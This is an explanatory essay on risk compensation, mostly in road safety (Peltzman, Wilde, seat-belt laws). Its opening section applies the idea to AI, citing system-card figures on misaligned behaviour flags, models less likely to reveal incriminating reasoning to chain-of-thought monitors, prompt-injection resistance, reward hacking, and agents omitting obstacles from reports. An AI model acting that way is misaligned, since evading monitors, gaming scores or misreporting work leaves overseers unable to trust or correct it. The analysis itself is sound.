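# Risk compensation and rising exposure: when safer technology does not reduce total harm

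## Why a lower failure rate does not settle the total harm

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when a device or a rule has made an activity safer. Researchers have studied it mostly on the roads, where some safety measures saved fewer lives than engineers had calculated. It is part of a wider problem, in which a technology fails less often per use but its total harm stays level or grows because people use it more, use it for riskier things, or watch it less. The problem is old for cars and flood defenses, and fairly new for AI systems, whose developers now publish figures on how often their models misbehave.

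OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is a useful example. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior (conduct that goes against what developers or users intend) as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. The simulation held the amount of work constant, but customers will not. If the halved rate carries over and customers give Astra twice as many tasks as they gave Sol, the number of serious incidents will be about the same as before. If they give it three times as many, the number will be about 50% higher.

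Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitoring software reads, though OpenAI has extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. Astra is also the company's first model at what it calls the Critical level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A failure that monitoring misses could therefore do more damage.

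### The four factors

Total harm, H, is the product of four quantities:

H = N · p · (1 − d) · L

- N is exposure, the amount of use: miles driven, flights, sessions with a chatbot, or actions by an agent (an AI system that acts through tools, such as running code or sending messages).
- p is the per-use failure rate, the share of uses in which something goes wrong.
- d is the share of failures that a person or a program catches before they do harm, so 1 − d is the share that gets through.
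- L is severity, the average harm done by a failure that nobody catches in time.

The equation is an identity. It multiplies uses by failures per use, uncaught failures per failure, and harm per uncaught failure, and each denominator cancels the term before it, leaving total harm. It therefore holds for any technology in any period and predicts nothing by itself. The dispute is entirely about how the other factors change when one of them does.

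Road-safety researchers have long used a shorter formula. Nilsson's *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (2004) multiplies exposure, accidents per unit of exposure (the risk) and people injured per accident (the consequence) to get the expected number of people injured. Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety*, a guideline for evaluating automated vehicles, uses the same three factors. A separate term for failures caught in time would add little there, because a crash is a failure that nobody averted. That term matters a great deal for an AI agent, because a filter or a person can stop a bad command before it runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection around a model, so that when one fails the others prevent harm, limit its consequences or alert staff. Layers that block a bad action or raise an alarm in time increase d, and layers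 that limit the consequences reduce L, but neither kind changes how often the model misbehaves.

Suppose a technology's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. At the old rate, 1,000 uses produced 10 failures. If use rises to 4,000, whether because of the improvement or for some other reason, there are 4 failures, 60% fewer than before. At 10,000 uses the total is back to 10, and at 12,000 it is 12.

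That calculation moves only N and p. In the next one all four factors move, with invented dollar amounts for severity.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (N) | 1,000 | 4,000 | × 4 |
| Per-use failure rate (p) | 1% | 0.1% | × 0.1 |
| Failures | 10 | 4 | × 0.4 |
| Share not caught (1 − d) | 20% | 40% | × 2 |
| Uncaught failures | 2 | 1.6 | × 0.8 |
| Severity (L) | $10,000 | $15,000 | × 1.5 |
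| Total harm (H) | $20,000 | $24,000 | × 1.2 |

Total harm is up 20%, even though there are fewer failures and fewer uncaught failures than before. All three adverse changes were needed to outweigh the tenfold fall in p, because the two largest multiply to only 8.

A small loss of vigilance increases total harm most, in proportion, when oversight is nearly perfect. If the share of failures that people and software catch falls from 99% to 98%, the share that gets through doubles, and so does total harm. A fall from 50% to 49% increases total harm by only 2%.

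An average failure rate can also fall without anything becoming safer. If 1,000 risky uses have a failure rate of 1%, 10 of them fail. Adding 9,000 trivial uses that never fail lowers the average rate to 0.1%, but there are still 10 failures.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as one use. Nilsson lists inhabitants, vehicles, vehicle-kilometers and person-kilometers as possible measures of exposure, and each gives a different rate. *Some implications of an event-based definition of exposure* (2015) proposes counting events instead. An event is any occasion, limited in space and time, that could lead to an accident, such as two road users coming close together. Each event is then a trial in the sense of probability theory. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a single action. Measuring failures per session instead of per action can reverse a trend. If an agent's failure rate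 per action halves from 0.1% to 0.05% while the average session grows from 20 actions to 100, expected failures per session rise from 0.02 to 0.05.

The identity is also limited because it counts only the harm caused by failures. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of better object detection, which improves surveillance and so increases the opportunities for harm, and concludes that "reliability is not safety". This kind of harm comes from a system that works as its operator wants, so a lower p does not reduce it.

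### Offset, and growth that would have come anyway

The offset is the share of an expected safety gain that is canceled by changes in behavior or exposure. The expected gain is the harm that would have occurred without the improvement minus the harm expected if the failure rate fell and nothing else changed. The offset is the actual harm minus that expected harm, divided by the expected gain. It is partial below 100% and full at 100%. Above 100%, total harm is higher than it would have been without the improvement.

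The first of those figures is the awkward one. Use of a technology grows for many reasons, such as lower prices, higher incomes or new features, and some of the growth would have come had safety stood still. Induced exposure is the extra use that happens because the technology became safer. Both kinds of growth add to total harm, but only induced exposure is an effect of the safety gain. The same history, in which 1,000 uses with 10 failures give way to 12,000 uses with 12 failures, supports quite different verdicts depending on how much of the growth was induced:

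| Uses that would have come anyway | Failures without the improvement | Failures expected with it | Actual failures | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 122% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 3 | 12 | 33% |
| 12,000 | 120 | 12 | 12 | 0% |

In the last row, total harm rose even though the improvement prevented 108 failures. So "total harm rose" and "the safety gain was cancelled" are separate claims that need separate evidence. Researchers cannot observe the left-hand column directly, so they have to estimate it, usually by comparison with places or periods that did not get the safer technology. A rise in total harm also does not show that people are worse off overall, since most extra use brings them something they wanted.

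There is some reason to expect induced exposure in AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers whether developers would deploy systems they had failed to make safe, and suggests that people "might adjust their usage to reflect the degree of safety achieved", especially when a failure would be costly. It cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which it misdates to 2017 (they happened in 2018 and 2019) and which had an estimated direct cost of $20 billion. The passage presents this adjustment as reassuring, because it means people hold back from dangerous systems. But if people use a system less when it is less safe, they presumably use it more when it is safer, and then each improvement in behavior weakens a restraint on N.

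### Riskier use, more use and weaker checking

People can respond to a safer technology by behaving more riskily in each use, by using it more, or by checking it less. Writers on the subject often treat these responses as one, although they affect different factors and require different evidence.

Riskier behavior within each use is the classic case. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a review of the road research, quotes the psychologists Gibson and Crooks, who argued in 1938 that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer. Better brakes shorten the distance a car needs to stop. The driver learns the new distance and keeps the same relative margin, which now allows a higher speed or a smaller gap to the car ahead. Even if the number of miles stays the same, p changes, and at higher speed so does L.

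A test-track figure can mislead because it holds the driver's behavior constant. Vrolix gives the example of an airbag that cuts the risk of injury in a crash by 25% for any given frequency and severity of crashes. Although the test measured the airbag correctly, drivers who go faster or take less care because they know it is there will get less than a 25% reduction on the road.

More use raises N, and on the road it can be hard to distinguish from riskier use. Vrolix reports that the economist Orr, in 1982, widened "driving intensity" to include more driving in hazardous weather, more tired or drunken driving, and a greater willingness to let teenagers drive. A trip through snow that a family would otherwise have put off adds miles that are more dangerous than average. Deaths per mile would reflect the added danger but not the increase in miles driven.

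Weaker checking affects d. A user who has approved several hundred of an agent's actions without incident may approve the next one without reading it, even if the agent, the tasks and the number of tasks have not changed.

Severity can rise along with any of these when people trust a system with more. *AI Safety* (2024) gives the extreme case of a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk for her hands is a safety measure, but it lets her climb higher before she falls, so she dies instead of breaking a few bones. The paper describes the same pattern in AI systems that become more powerful before their first safety failure. The argument is valid, but it needs strong premises: that failure is certain, that the safety measure can only postpone it, and that a later failure is always worse. The paper concedes in a footnote that the last premise may not hold even for the climber, since above a fatal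 height it makes no difference how far she falls. Where a safety measure does lower the chance of failure, the net effect depends on how much p falls and how much L rises.

### The names for the effect

In the road literature, risk compensation means that road users adapt their behavior to changes they perceive as improving safety. The idea goes back at least to Gibson and Crooks. "Behavioral adaptation", a term the OECD used in a 1997 report, is broader and covers every change in behavior that a safety measure causes, including changes for the better.

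The Peltzman effect is risk compensation in response to safety regulation. It is named after Sam Peltzman, a University of Chicago economist who argued in 1975 that American car-safety rules had not reduced highway deaths. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says the rules made accidents more frequent but less harmful, leaving driver deaths unaffected. Other scholars have questioned this finding.

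In 1982, the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed the stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis, that people return to a fixed level of accepted risk, so safety devices alone do not lower it. According to Vrolix, Peltzman's theory does not predict how large the offset will be, while Wilde's predicts that it will be virtually complete.

### Rates without exposure

Nilsson complained that analysts who calculate a risk very often hide or leave out the exposure figure behind it, which loses information. Similarly, AI developers mostly report misbehavior as a rate per test or per interaction, which does not include the total exposure, N.

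OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large improvement against prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a web page or document are meant to redirect an agent. The share of attacks that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attacks succeeded independently of one another, an agent would have an even chance of at least one failure after about 18 attacks at the old rate and about 330 at the new one. The number of successful attacks in a month also depends on how many attacks the agent meets, and agents that read more of the web will meet more of them.

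Failure rates in tests also don't measure how often failures occur in actual use. OpenAI built some of its benchmarks from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". In the coding simulation, a monitor flags only the misbehavior it detects, so fewer flags may mean fewer failures or failures that are harder to detect. On September 9, OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

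Comparisons of failure rates between models also leave out how much each model is used. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan's tracker of reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task. The rates ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If those rates held in ordinary use, Astra would produce as many cases as Gemini 3.8 Flash once people used it about 80 times as much.

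The value of d can also fall while p stays level. Zvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A user who checks an agent by reading its report therefore loses some oversight.

Some publications report individual cases instead of rates. In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports on unexpected or concerning model behavior from the preceding six months, under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Case reports can show how a failure happened and what it did, but six of them cannot establish how often such failures occur. Incident databases count events but not uses, so unlike tests, they cannot provide a failure rate. TIME reported that entries in the AI Incident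 Database, a crowd-sourced archive of news coverage, rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024 and had passed the 2024 total by October 2025, in part because the media were paying more attention. Even if coverage had stayed constant, a rising count would not show that the systems had become less safe. If incidents rose 50% in a year when use doubled, incidents per use would have fallen by a quarter.

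## Why people take more risk when something becomes safer

### Peltzman's driver

Peltzman's explanation starts with a driver who wants to stay alive but also wants things that put her at risk, such as a shorter trip or the pleasure of speed. He called these "driving intensity". His diagram, which Vrolix reproduces in adapted form, plots the driver's probability of death against driving intensity. A line rising from the origin shows the risk at each level of intensity, and a safety device makes that line less steep. If the driver changed nothing, she would keep the whole gain in safety. But each extra bit of intensity now adds less risk than before, so she drives harder, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. She settles at a point further along the new line.

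Peltzman studied devices that the US government made compulsory in the mid to late 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists them: seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windshield, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system. All except the brakes protect people in a crash rather than prevent one. If these devices halve a driver's chance of dying in any given crash, and she responds by driving in a way that causes 30% more crashes, her own risk of death falls by 35%, while the risk to the pedestrians around her rises by 30%.

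Peltzman reported a shift of this kind in American data from 1947 to 1972. The rules had not affected the overall highway death rate, but deaths had moved from drivers to pedestrians, and accidents with property damage had increased. The shift is better evidence for his theory than the overall death rate is. If the devices had only worked less well than engineers expected, the death rate would also have been higher than predicted, but there would have been no reason for more pedestrians to die. His statistics were weak, however. He told Chicago Booth Review that the paper was "a primitive piece of work" and that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) pointed out that other researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths. Peltzman says his critics accept the theory of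 an offsetting response but dispute its size.

*Regulation of Automobile Safety* suggests why compulsory safety devices in particular might lead drivers to take more risk. It argues that regulation probably reduced drivers' losses from an accident by more than the market would have done. Drivers then had more protection than they would have chosen to buy, and could give up some of it by driving faster.

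Vrolix also describes a later version of the theory, by Dulisse, in which the safety measure works like a gift of extra safety and doesn't change the rate at which the driver can trade safety for speed. As with a pay rise, she will probably use part of the gift to drive faster and keep the rest, so she ends up safer than before but less safe than the engineers calculated. Peltzman's device also reduces the risk added by driving faster, which gives her a reason to choose more speed and less safety. Her response could therefore cancel the whole safety gain or even leave her less safe than before.

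### A worked example

A small model shows what the size of the offset depends on. It is an illustration with invented numbers. A driver chooses an intensity, x, to maximize

b·x − c·x²/2 − a·x²/2

The first term is the benefit of driving harder, such as time saved. The second reduces the benefit of each extra unit of x to b − c·x, so the benefit of driving harder still falls faster when c is larger. The third term is the expected harm to the driver, where a measures how dangerous the car and the road are. The driver stops increasing x when the next unit would add as much expected harm (a·x) as benefit (b − c·x). This gives x = b/(a + c), and her expected harm is a·x²/2.

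Let b be 1, and let a safety device halve a from 1 to 0.5. If x stayed the same, expected harm would halve. But the driver chooses again, and the result depends on c:

| c | Change in intensity | Change in expected harm | Offset | Change in the driver's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +11% | −38% | 23% | +11% |
| 0.71 | +41% | none | 100% | +41% |
| 0 | +100% | +100% | 300% | +100% |

The same device, given to an equally rational driver, can reduce harm by more than a third, leave it unchanged or double it. The percentage change depends on c, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra risk runs out. It does not depend on b, so a strong taste for speed does not by itself produce a large offset. When danger falls from a₁ to a₂, harm stays the same if c equals √(a₁·a₂), which is about 0.71 here. The value of c cannot be derived from theory, so researchers have to measure either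 c or the offset itself.

For most drivers c is probably well above zero, because traffic, speed limits and discomfort reduce what they gain by driving harder. A racing driver gains a great deal from going slightly faster, and in racing, riskier driving seems to have fully offset the safety improvements. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

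Generalizing from racing to ordinary roads would be unwise, as the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans points out in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter on the website Science Serving Society. Drivers in the Indianapolis 500 died at 1,400 times the average American rate per unit of distance, and he doubts that the same process governs behavior at both levels of danger.

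Evans also doubts that ordinary drivers maximize anything like this. Most mathematical versions of the theory assume that drivers trade crash risk against travel time, but people wait for elevators that are slower than the stairs and then amble to their cars. A survey in Kuwait one August found that 30% of car occupants had no particular destination and were driving around to keep cool in the air conditioning. A drunk driver on a Saturday night does not speed up to get home three minutes earlier. The first two examples count mainly against travel time as the motive, since drivers could just as easily be trading risk for comfort or fun. The drunk driver is a more serious problem for the theory. Evans treats such a crash as typical of fatal ones, so drivers who calculate badly or not at all may account for many of the deaths that the theory is meant to explain.

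### Wilde's target level of risk

Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis predicts how much riskier behaviour will offset a safety improvement. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) concluded that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept, which he called the target level of risk. *Accident Models* (2011), a longer statement of the theory in the ILO Encyclopaedia, compares this target to the setting on a thermostat. Drivers continually compare the risk they perceive with the risk they accept. If the road feels safer than they require, they speed up or pay less attention, and if it feels more dangerous, they take more care. Their actions over a year add up to the accident rate, which in turn affects how dangerous the survivors think the roads are. According to the theory, better brakes or wider lanes therefore change the accident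 rate only temporarily, and a lasting change requires a change in the level of risk people accept.

In Wilde's theory, a driver moves along the new, flatter line in Peltzman's diagram until her probability of death returns to its original level. Wilde therefore favored measures that change how much risk people want to take, such as rewards for driving without an accident.

The ILO Encyclopaedia entry illustrates the theory with an imaginary cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette. Smokers respond by smoking twice as many, so each runs the same risk as before. Fewer people quit and more start, so deaths from smoking rise. People then give up other unhealthy habits, and the total death rate from lifestyle stays about the same. In this example, only concern for health limits smoking. Real smokers are also limited by the cost of cigarettes, the time they have to smoke and their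 desire for another. These limits play the same role as c in the driver model, and a large offset is not surprising when they are left out.

Wilde's target is also closer to Peltzman's trade-off than it first appears. The entry defines it as the level of risk at which people believe the overall benefit of their travel is greatest. But the driver in the worked example also maximizes her overall benefit, and the risk she settles on changes when a device makes driving safer. It returns to its old level only if c is about 0.71. If people set the target by weighing the benefits of speed against its dangers, a device that makes speed less dangerous should normally change the target too. Wilde needs a reason why the target would stay fixed, and the entry does not give one.

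### Sweden changes sides

The best-known evidence for Wilde's theory comes from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on September 3, 1967. Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* puts the country's population at 8 million and its motor vehicles at 2 million. Millions of people had to reverse their habits overnight, yet deaths and injuries fell sharply. John Adams of University College London said that dire warnings in the press and on television had given the whole country a "false sense of insecurity", so people drove with the utmost care (Commercial Motor, *Adams*, 1987). Wilde reports that serious accidents also fell when Iceland switched.

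Sweden's accident rates rose back to their previous levels within a year, according to Vrolix. Wilde argues that this happened because drivers at first overestimated the danger and became less careful once they discovered their mistake.

The episode is good evidence that people drive more carefully when they feel less safe, and that the effect can be large enough to reverse the direction of an expected change. It is much weaker evidence that drivers aim for a fixed level of risk. Once they had learned the new side of the road, it was presumably about as dangerous as the old one, so Peltzman's theory also implies that they would return to their old habits. Testing the two theories against each other requires a change that makes the roads permanently safer. Wilde predicts that the accident rate will still return to its old level, while Peltzman's theory allows part of the gain to last.

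### Evans's feedback factor

Evans proposed a way to describe what happens after a change without assuming any explanation for it. He compares the reduction in harm that engineers would expect if nobody changed their behavior with the reduction that actually occurs:

actual reduction = (1 + f) × expected reduction

The factor f measures the feedback from human behavior. If f is 0, the engineers' estimate was right. If it is −1, the measure had no effect. Values in between mean people used up part of the gain, and values below −1 mean the measure made things worse. If f is above 0, people became more careful and the gain was larger than expected. The offset, as a share of the expected gain, is −f, so an offset of 23% means f is −0.23.

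Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it names the observation after one possible cause and implies that responses vary less than they do. He classified 24 changes by their value of f and found examples in every range, though he thought most of the data were too uncertain to give exact figures. For laws that require seat belts, he put f close to 0.

Evans and Herman asked drivers in a stationary car to judge the last moment at which they would cross in front of an approaching car, and varied how fast the stationary car could accelerate. Better acceleration gave the drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it, or roughly 74%, by accepting shorter gaps. This figure measures the offset in safety margin, not in crashes.

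Painted crosswalks are Evans's clearest case of a measure that did harm. Herms followed 400 marked and 400 unmarked crosswalks for five years. Vehicles hit 177 pedestrians in the marked crosswalks and 31 in the unmarked ones. More people used the marked crosswalks, but the rate per user was still about twice as high. Evans suggests that the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security without making drivers more careful.

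The formula also works for changes that should increase harm. A driver's risk of death or serious injury was 2.35 times as high in a collision between two small cars as in one between two large cars. Yet crashes between small cars caused 30% fewer injuries and deaths relative to the number of registered cars, after correcting for drivers' ages, so they must have happened only about 30% as often. Taken at face value, this gives an f of about −1.2. But some of this apparent response to the car could be a difference between buyers. People who buy small cars may already be more cautious, and Evans mentions a suggestion that drivers inclined to speed choose larger cars.

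### Can the theory of a fixed target be refuted?

Risk homeostasis requires f to be −1 for every measure that doesn't change people's target level of risk, at least once they have had time to adjust. Evans considers the theory refuted because most of the values he found are not −1. He adds that the risk of driving varies too much between places and periods. Deaths per mile on some rural American roads were more than nine times as high as on urban Interstates, and the national rate in 1921 was more than ten times the rate in 1988. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour rather than per mile, and people drive faster on better roads, but Evans argues that no plausible correction for speed could remove differences that large.

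O'Neill and Williams (1998), in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, object to the thermostat analogy. A thermostat sends a signal to a furnace, but they see no comparable signal that could tell millions of separate drivers to take a little more or less risk so that the national accident rate stays constant. This is a strong objection to the idea of a regulated national rate, but a weaker one to the claim that individuals adjust to what they can feel. O'Neill and Williams accept that drivers may go faster with better brakes or headlights, but they deny that such adjustments, which must vary from driver to driver, would together return the death rate to its old level.

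The two sides also disagree about the long-run figures. O'Neill and Williams quote Wilde as saying that between 1927 and 1987, American road deaths per inhabitant showed no clear trend, while deaths per kilometer fell by a factor of about nine. Wilde takes the first figure as support for his theory. But together the figures imply that distance driven per inhabitant rose about ninefold. Deaths per hour of driving could have stayed constant only if average speed had also risen about ninefold, which it clearly did not. The hourly risk must therefore have fallen a long way, although the ILO Encyclopaedia entry says that safer cars and roads cannot reduce it. Deaths per inhabitant also fell, according to O'Neill and Williams, by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18% by the time they wrote.

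Wilde replies that the target itself changes. In a recession, people have less to gain from driving, so they accept less risk. The ILO Encyclopaedia entry accordingly claims that deaths per head have not trended downward once periods of high unemployment are taken into account. Wilde's *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety* links economic fluctuations to road deaths per head in seven countries and interprets the link as a change in accepted risk. The theory also allows for temporary departures from the target while people learn how dangerous a change is, and for lasting ones if they keep misjudging it.

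Each of these allowances is reasonable, but together they make the theory very hard to test. If deaths fall after a safety measure, the target may have changed, drivers may still be learning, or they may be overestimating the danger. Vrolix cites another road-safety researcher, Elvik, who complains that Wilde does not explain how people set their target or how anyone could measure it. If the death rate is the only evidence for the target, any death rate is consistent with the theory.

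Researchers have tried to measure accepted risk separately. *Behind the Wheel of a Truck Simulator* describes the Vienna Risk-Taking Test, which is based on Wilde's theory. People watch 24 traffic situations twice each, and on the second viewing they press a key at the point where they would no longer carry out the maneuver. The test then scores each person's willingness to take risks in traffic. To test homeostasis, researchers would need to check whether such scores predict accident rates, and whether the rates return to the predicted level after cars become safer. Wilde's work on the economy could also provide a test if he specified the relation between unemployment and deaths in advance. If homeostasis holds, safety measures should have no lasting effect on deaths beyond the level expected from unemployment.

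The most favorable experimental evidence comes from a driving simulator. Hoyes and colleagues, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, suggest that earlier studies may have failed to find homeostasis because drivers had no means of canceling the change in risk. When their own study provided the means, drivers overcompensated on specific behaviors, which they count as support for Wilde. The result shows that a large response is possible, but overcompensation on some behaviors does not mean that risk returned to its old level, and drivers in a simulator face no danger of injury from a crash.

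Evans says both that data have refuted the theory and that it is irrefutable, because he is describing two versions of it. The early version clearly predicted that the accident rate per hour would stay constant, which turned out to be wrong. The later, irrefutable version says that drivers keep some inner feeling of risk constant. Evans accepts that this could be true, and that a driver on a modern freeway may feel about as safe as one on a country road in 1920. But deaths can fall a lot while that feeling stays the same, so the later version gives no reason to expect drivers to cancel out the whole safety gain.

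### Who gains and who pays

A safety device never makes Peltzman's driver worse off, as long as she understands it, because she could drive as she did before and keep the whole reduction in risk. If she drives faster instead, she must value the time more than the safety she gives up. In the worked example, her net benefit rises even when her expected harm doubles. The Adam Smith Institute's *Risky Business* goes further, claiming that where risks are voluntary, people's own choices ensure an optimal number of accidents.

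This argument assumes that people judge the risk correctly. The pedestrians on Herms's painted crosswalks apparently did not, and they seem to have gained little in return for the extra danger. Similarly, in the model with c at 0.71, a driver who wrongly believes that a useless device has halved the danger doubles her expected harm and loses 17% of her net benefit.

The model also assumes that the person who takes the risk is the one who bears it, but a pedestrian hit by a faster car did not choose the speed. The model can include such people if the driver's intensity also causes them an expected harm of e·x²/2, which she ignores. Suppose that the device protects only people inside the car, so that e stays the same. With a halved, the percentage increase in harm to outsiders equals the offset, so even a partial offset, which leaves the driver safer, puts them in more danger. If c is 4, for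 example, the driver's own risk falls by 38% and theirs rises by 23%.

With c at 0.71, the driver's own risk is unchanged and the risk to outsiders doubles. This resembles what Peltzman reported, with driver deaths level and more pedestrians killed. Whether society as a whole gains depends on e:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's benefit, net of her own risk | 0.293 | 0.414 | +0.121 |
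| Harm to outsiders if e = 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.172 | +0.086 |
| Harm to outsiders if e = 1 | 0.172 | 0.343 | +0.172 |

If outsiders initially bear half as much expected harm as the driver (e = 0.5), their combined harm rises by a third, but the driver gains more than the outsiders lose. If outsiders initially bear as much as she does (e = 1), they lose more than she gains. The break-even point is an e of about 0.71. More generally, an increase in total harm is still a net gain when the value of the extra speed or travel, minus the added risk to those who chose it, exceeds the added harm to everyone else. Making this comparison requires measuring minutes and injuries in the same unit. Even when there is a net gain, pedestrians are worse off unless drivers compensate them, which drivers rarely do in advance.

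Berlemann and Matthes (2013), in *Positive Externalities from Active Car Safety Systems*, show that drivers can choose too little safety even when they must pay for the accidents they cause. In their model, two drivers share the road, and whoever causes an accident pays for all the damage. Each driver buys safety until another unit costs as much as it saves her. But her safety also makes the other driver less likely to cause an accident, and reduces the damage when he does. She gains nothing from either effect, so both drivers choose less safety than would be best for the two together. Berlemann and Matthes found evidence in German accident data that anti-lock brakes and electronic stability systems reduce the damage in accidents the other driver causes.

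Some devices protect people both inside and outside the car. If a better brake halves e along with a, the harm to outsiders changes in the same proportion as the harm to the driver. Both fall 38% when c is 4, stay the same when c is 0.71 and double when c is 0. If drivers respond the same way to both devices, pedestrians are therefore better off with brakes that prevent crashes than with padding that protects only the people inside.

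## What seat-belt laws did to deaths and driving

A seat belt protects its wearer but nobody outside the car, which makes it unusually useful for testing whether drivers compensate. If belted drivers become more careless, they will hit more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Economists therefore count deaths among car occupants and non-occupants separately after a belt law. Occupant deaths reflect both the belt's protection and any change in driving, while non-occupant deaths should reflect only the change in driving.

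Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* quotes a range of laboratory estimates for how much a seat belt cuts an occupant's risk of dying in a crash. The middle of that range is 45%. Suppose belts are that effective and a law raises their use from zero to 20% of occupants. Occupant deaths should then fall by 9%. If crashes also become 5% more frequent, occupant deaths fall by only about 4%, and non-occupant deaths rise by 5%.

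### Peltzman's forecast

Peltzman published his study in 1975, nearly a decade before New York passed the first American law requiring people to wear seat belts. He studied rules that required manufacturers to fit belts and other safety devices, whether or not anyone used them. Engineering studies implied that without the devices, annual road deaths would have been 20% higher.

Streff (1986), in *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering*, describes how Peltzman looked for this gain. He first related death rates from 1947 to 1965 to driving speed, alcohol consumption, the amount of driving by young people, income, the cost of medical care and car repairs, and a time trend. He then used the equation to forecast deaths for 1966 to 1972 and attributed any difference from the actual figures to the regulations. Peltzman told Chicago Booth Review that he had asked a research assistant to measure the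 benefit this way, and the assistant found none. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes Peltzman's paper as calling this the result he could put forward "most confidently". His *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, from the same year as that paper, is more cautious about drivers, saying only that the evidence is broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

The method attributes the effects of any other changes after 1965 to the regulations. It also depends on the equation still holding in later years, which it apparently did not. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Some variables were correlated with each other, others were chosen arbitrarily, and important factors were missing.

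In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Leon Robertson argued that Peltzman's death rates combined deaths that should have been counted separately. If more people take up motorcycling, for instance, non-occupant deaths will rise even if car drivers behave as before. When Robertson accounted for motorcycles and dropped some of Peltzman's indirect measures, the results indicated that regulation had reduced deaths and had not affected pedestrians.

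Other re-examinations also found less offset than Peltzman had. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behavior, but the engineering effect of the safety devices was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offset.

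In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, Robertson (1981) used data on individual vehicles instead of national totals. From 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, he estimated that safety standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. That result counts against Peltzman, but it does not isolate the effect of belts, because the standards also included better brakes, which protect people outside the car.

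### Laws that arrived at different times

Laws requiring people to wear seat belts allowed a better test. Science Serving Society's *Occupant protection* dates the first such law in a place with many cars to December 22, 1970, in the Australian state of Victoria. Laws increased belt use much more than earlier publicity campaigns had. In the United States, every state except New Hampshire passed a general belt law between 1984 and 1995, so researchers could compare states with a law to those still without one.

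The laws also differed in how they were enforced. Primary laws let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while secondary laws let them fine a driver for it only if they have stopped her for something else. Cohen and Einav estimate that primary laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points and secondary laws by about 11.

In 1991, William Evans (not the Leonard Evans of the feedback factor) and John Graham published a study of traffic deaths in all 50 states from 1975 to 1987. Occupant deaths had fallen about as much as engineers predicted, and had fallen most in states with primary enforcement. Evans and Graham found weak evidence that deaths had risen among some non-occupants, but the increase was small compared with the number of lives saved. They warned that drivers might need several more years to finish adjusting.

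Cohen and Einav list this study among those that found a significant rise in non-occupant deaths, though Evans and Graham described the result less strongly. Cohen and Einav also list Harvey and Durbin (1986), who found such a rise in Britain, and Asch and colleagues (1991), who found that New Jersey's law was followed by fewer deaths per accident but more accidents. Most of the earlier studies compared deaths before and after a single law, so, like Peltzman's, they could not separate the law's effect from other changes at the time.

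### When danger makes people buckle up

Some researchers used the actual rate of belt use instead of the presence of a law, and found more deaths, both inside and outside cars, where more people wore belts. This is probably because people buckle up when they expect danger, rather than because belts kill their wearers. Virginia Tech's *If you think seatbelt use inconvenient, consider the inconvenience of being injured* (2013) describes data from 100 instrumented vehicles, in which occasional belt users were more likely to buckle up for trips on high-speed roads. Bad weather or a run of fatal crashes could similarly raise belt use across a whole state.

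Danger increases both belt use and deaths, so the correlation between the two does not measure the effect of belts. Economists call belt use "endogenous" for this reason. According to Cohen and Einav, this is probably why Garbacz, who found little or no offset in 1985, later reported results that led him to accept risk compensation.

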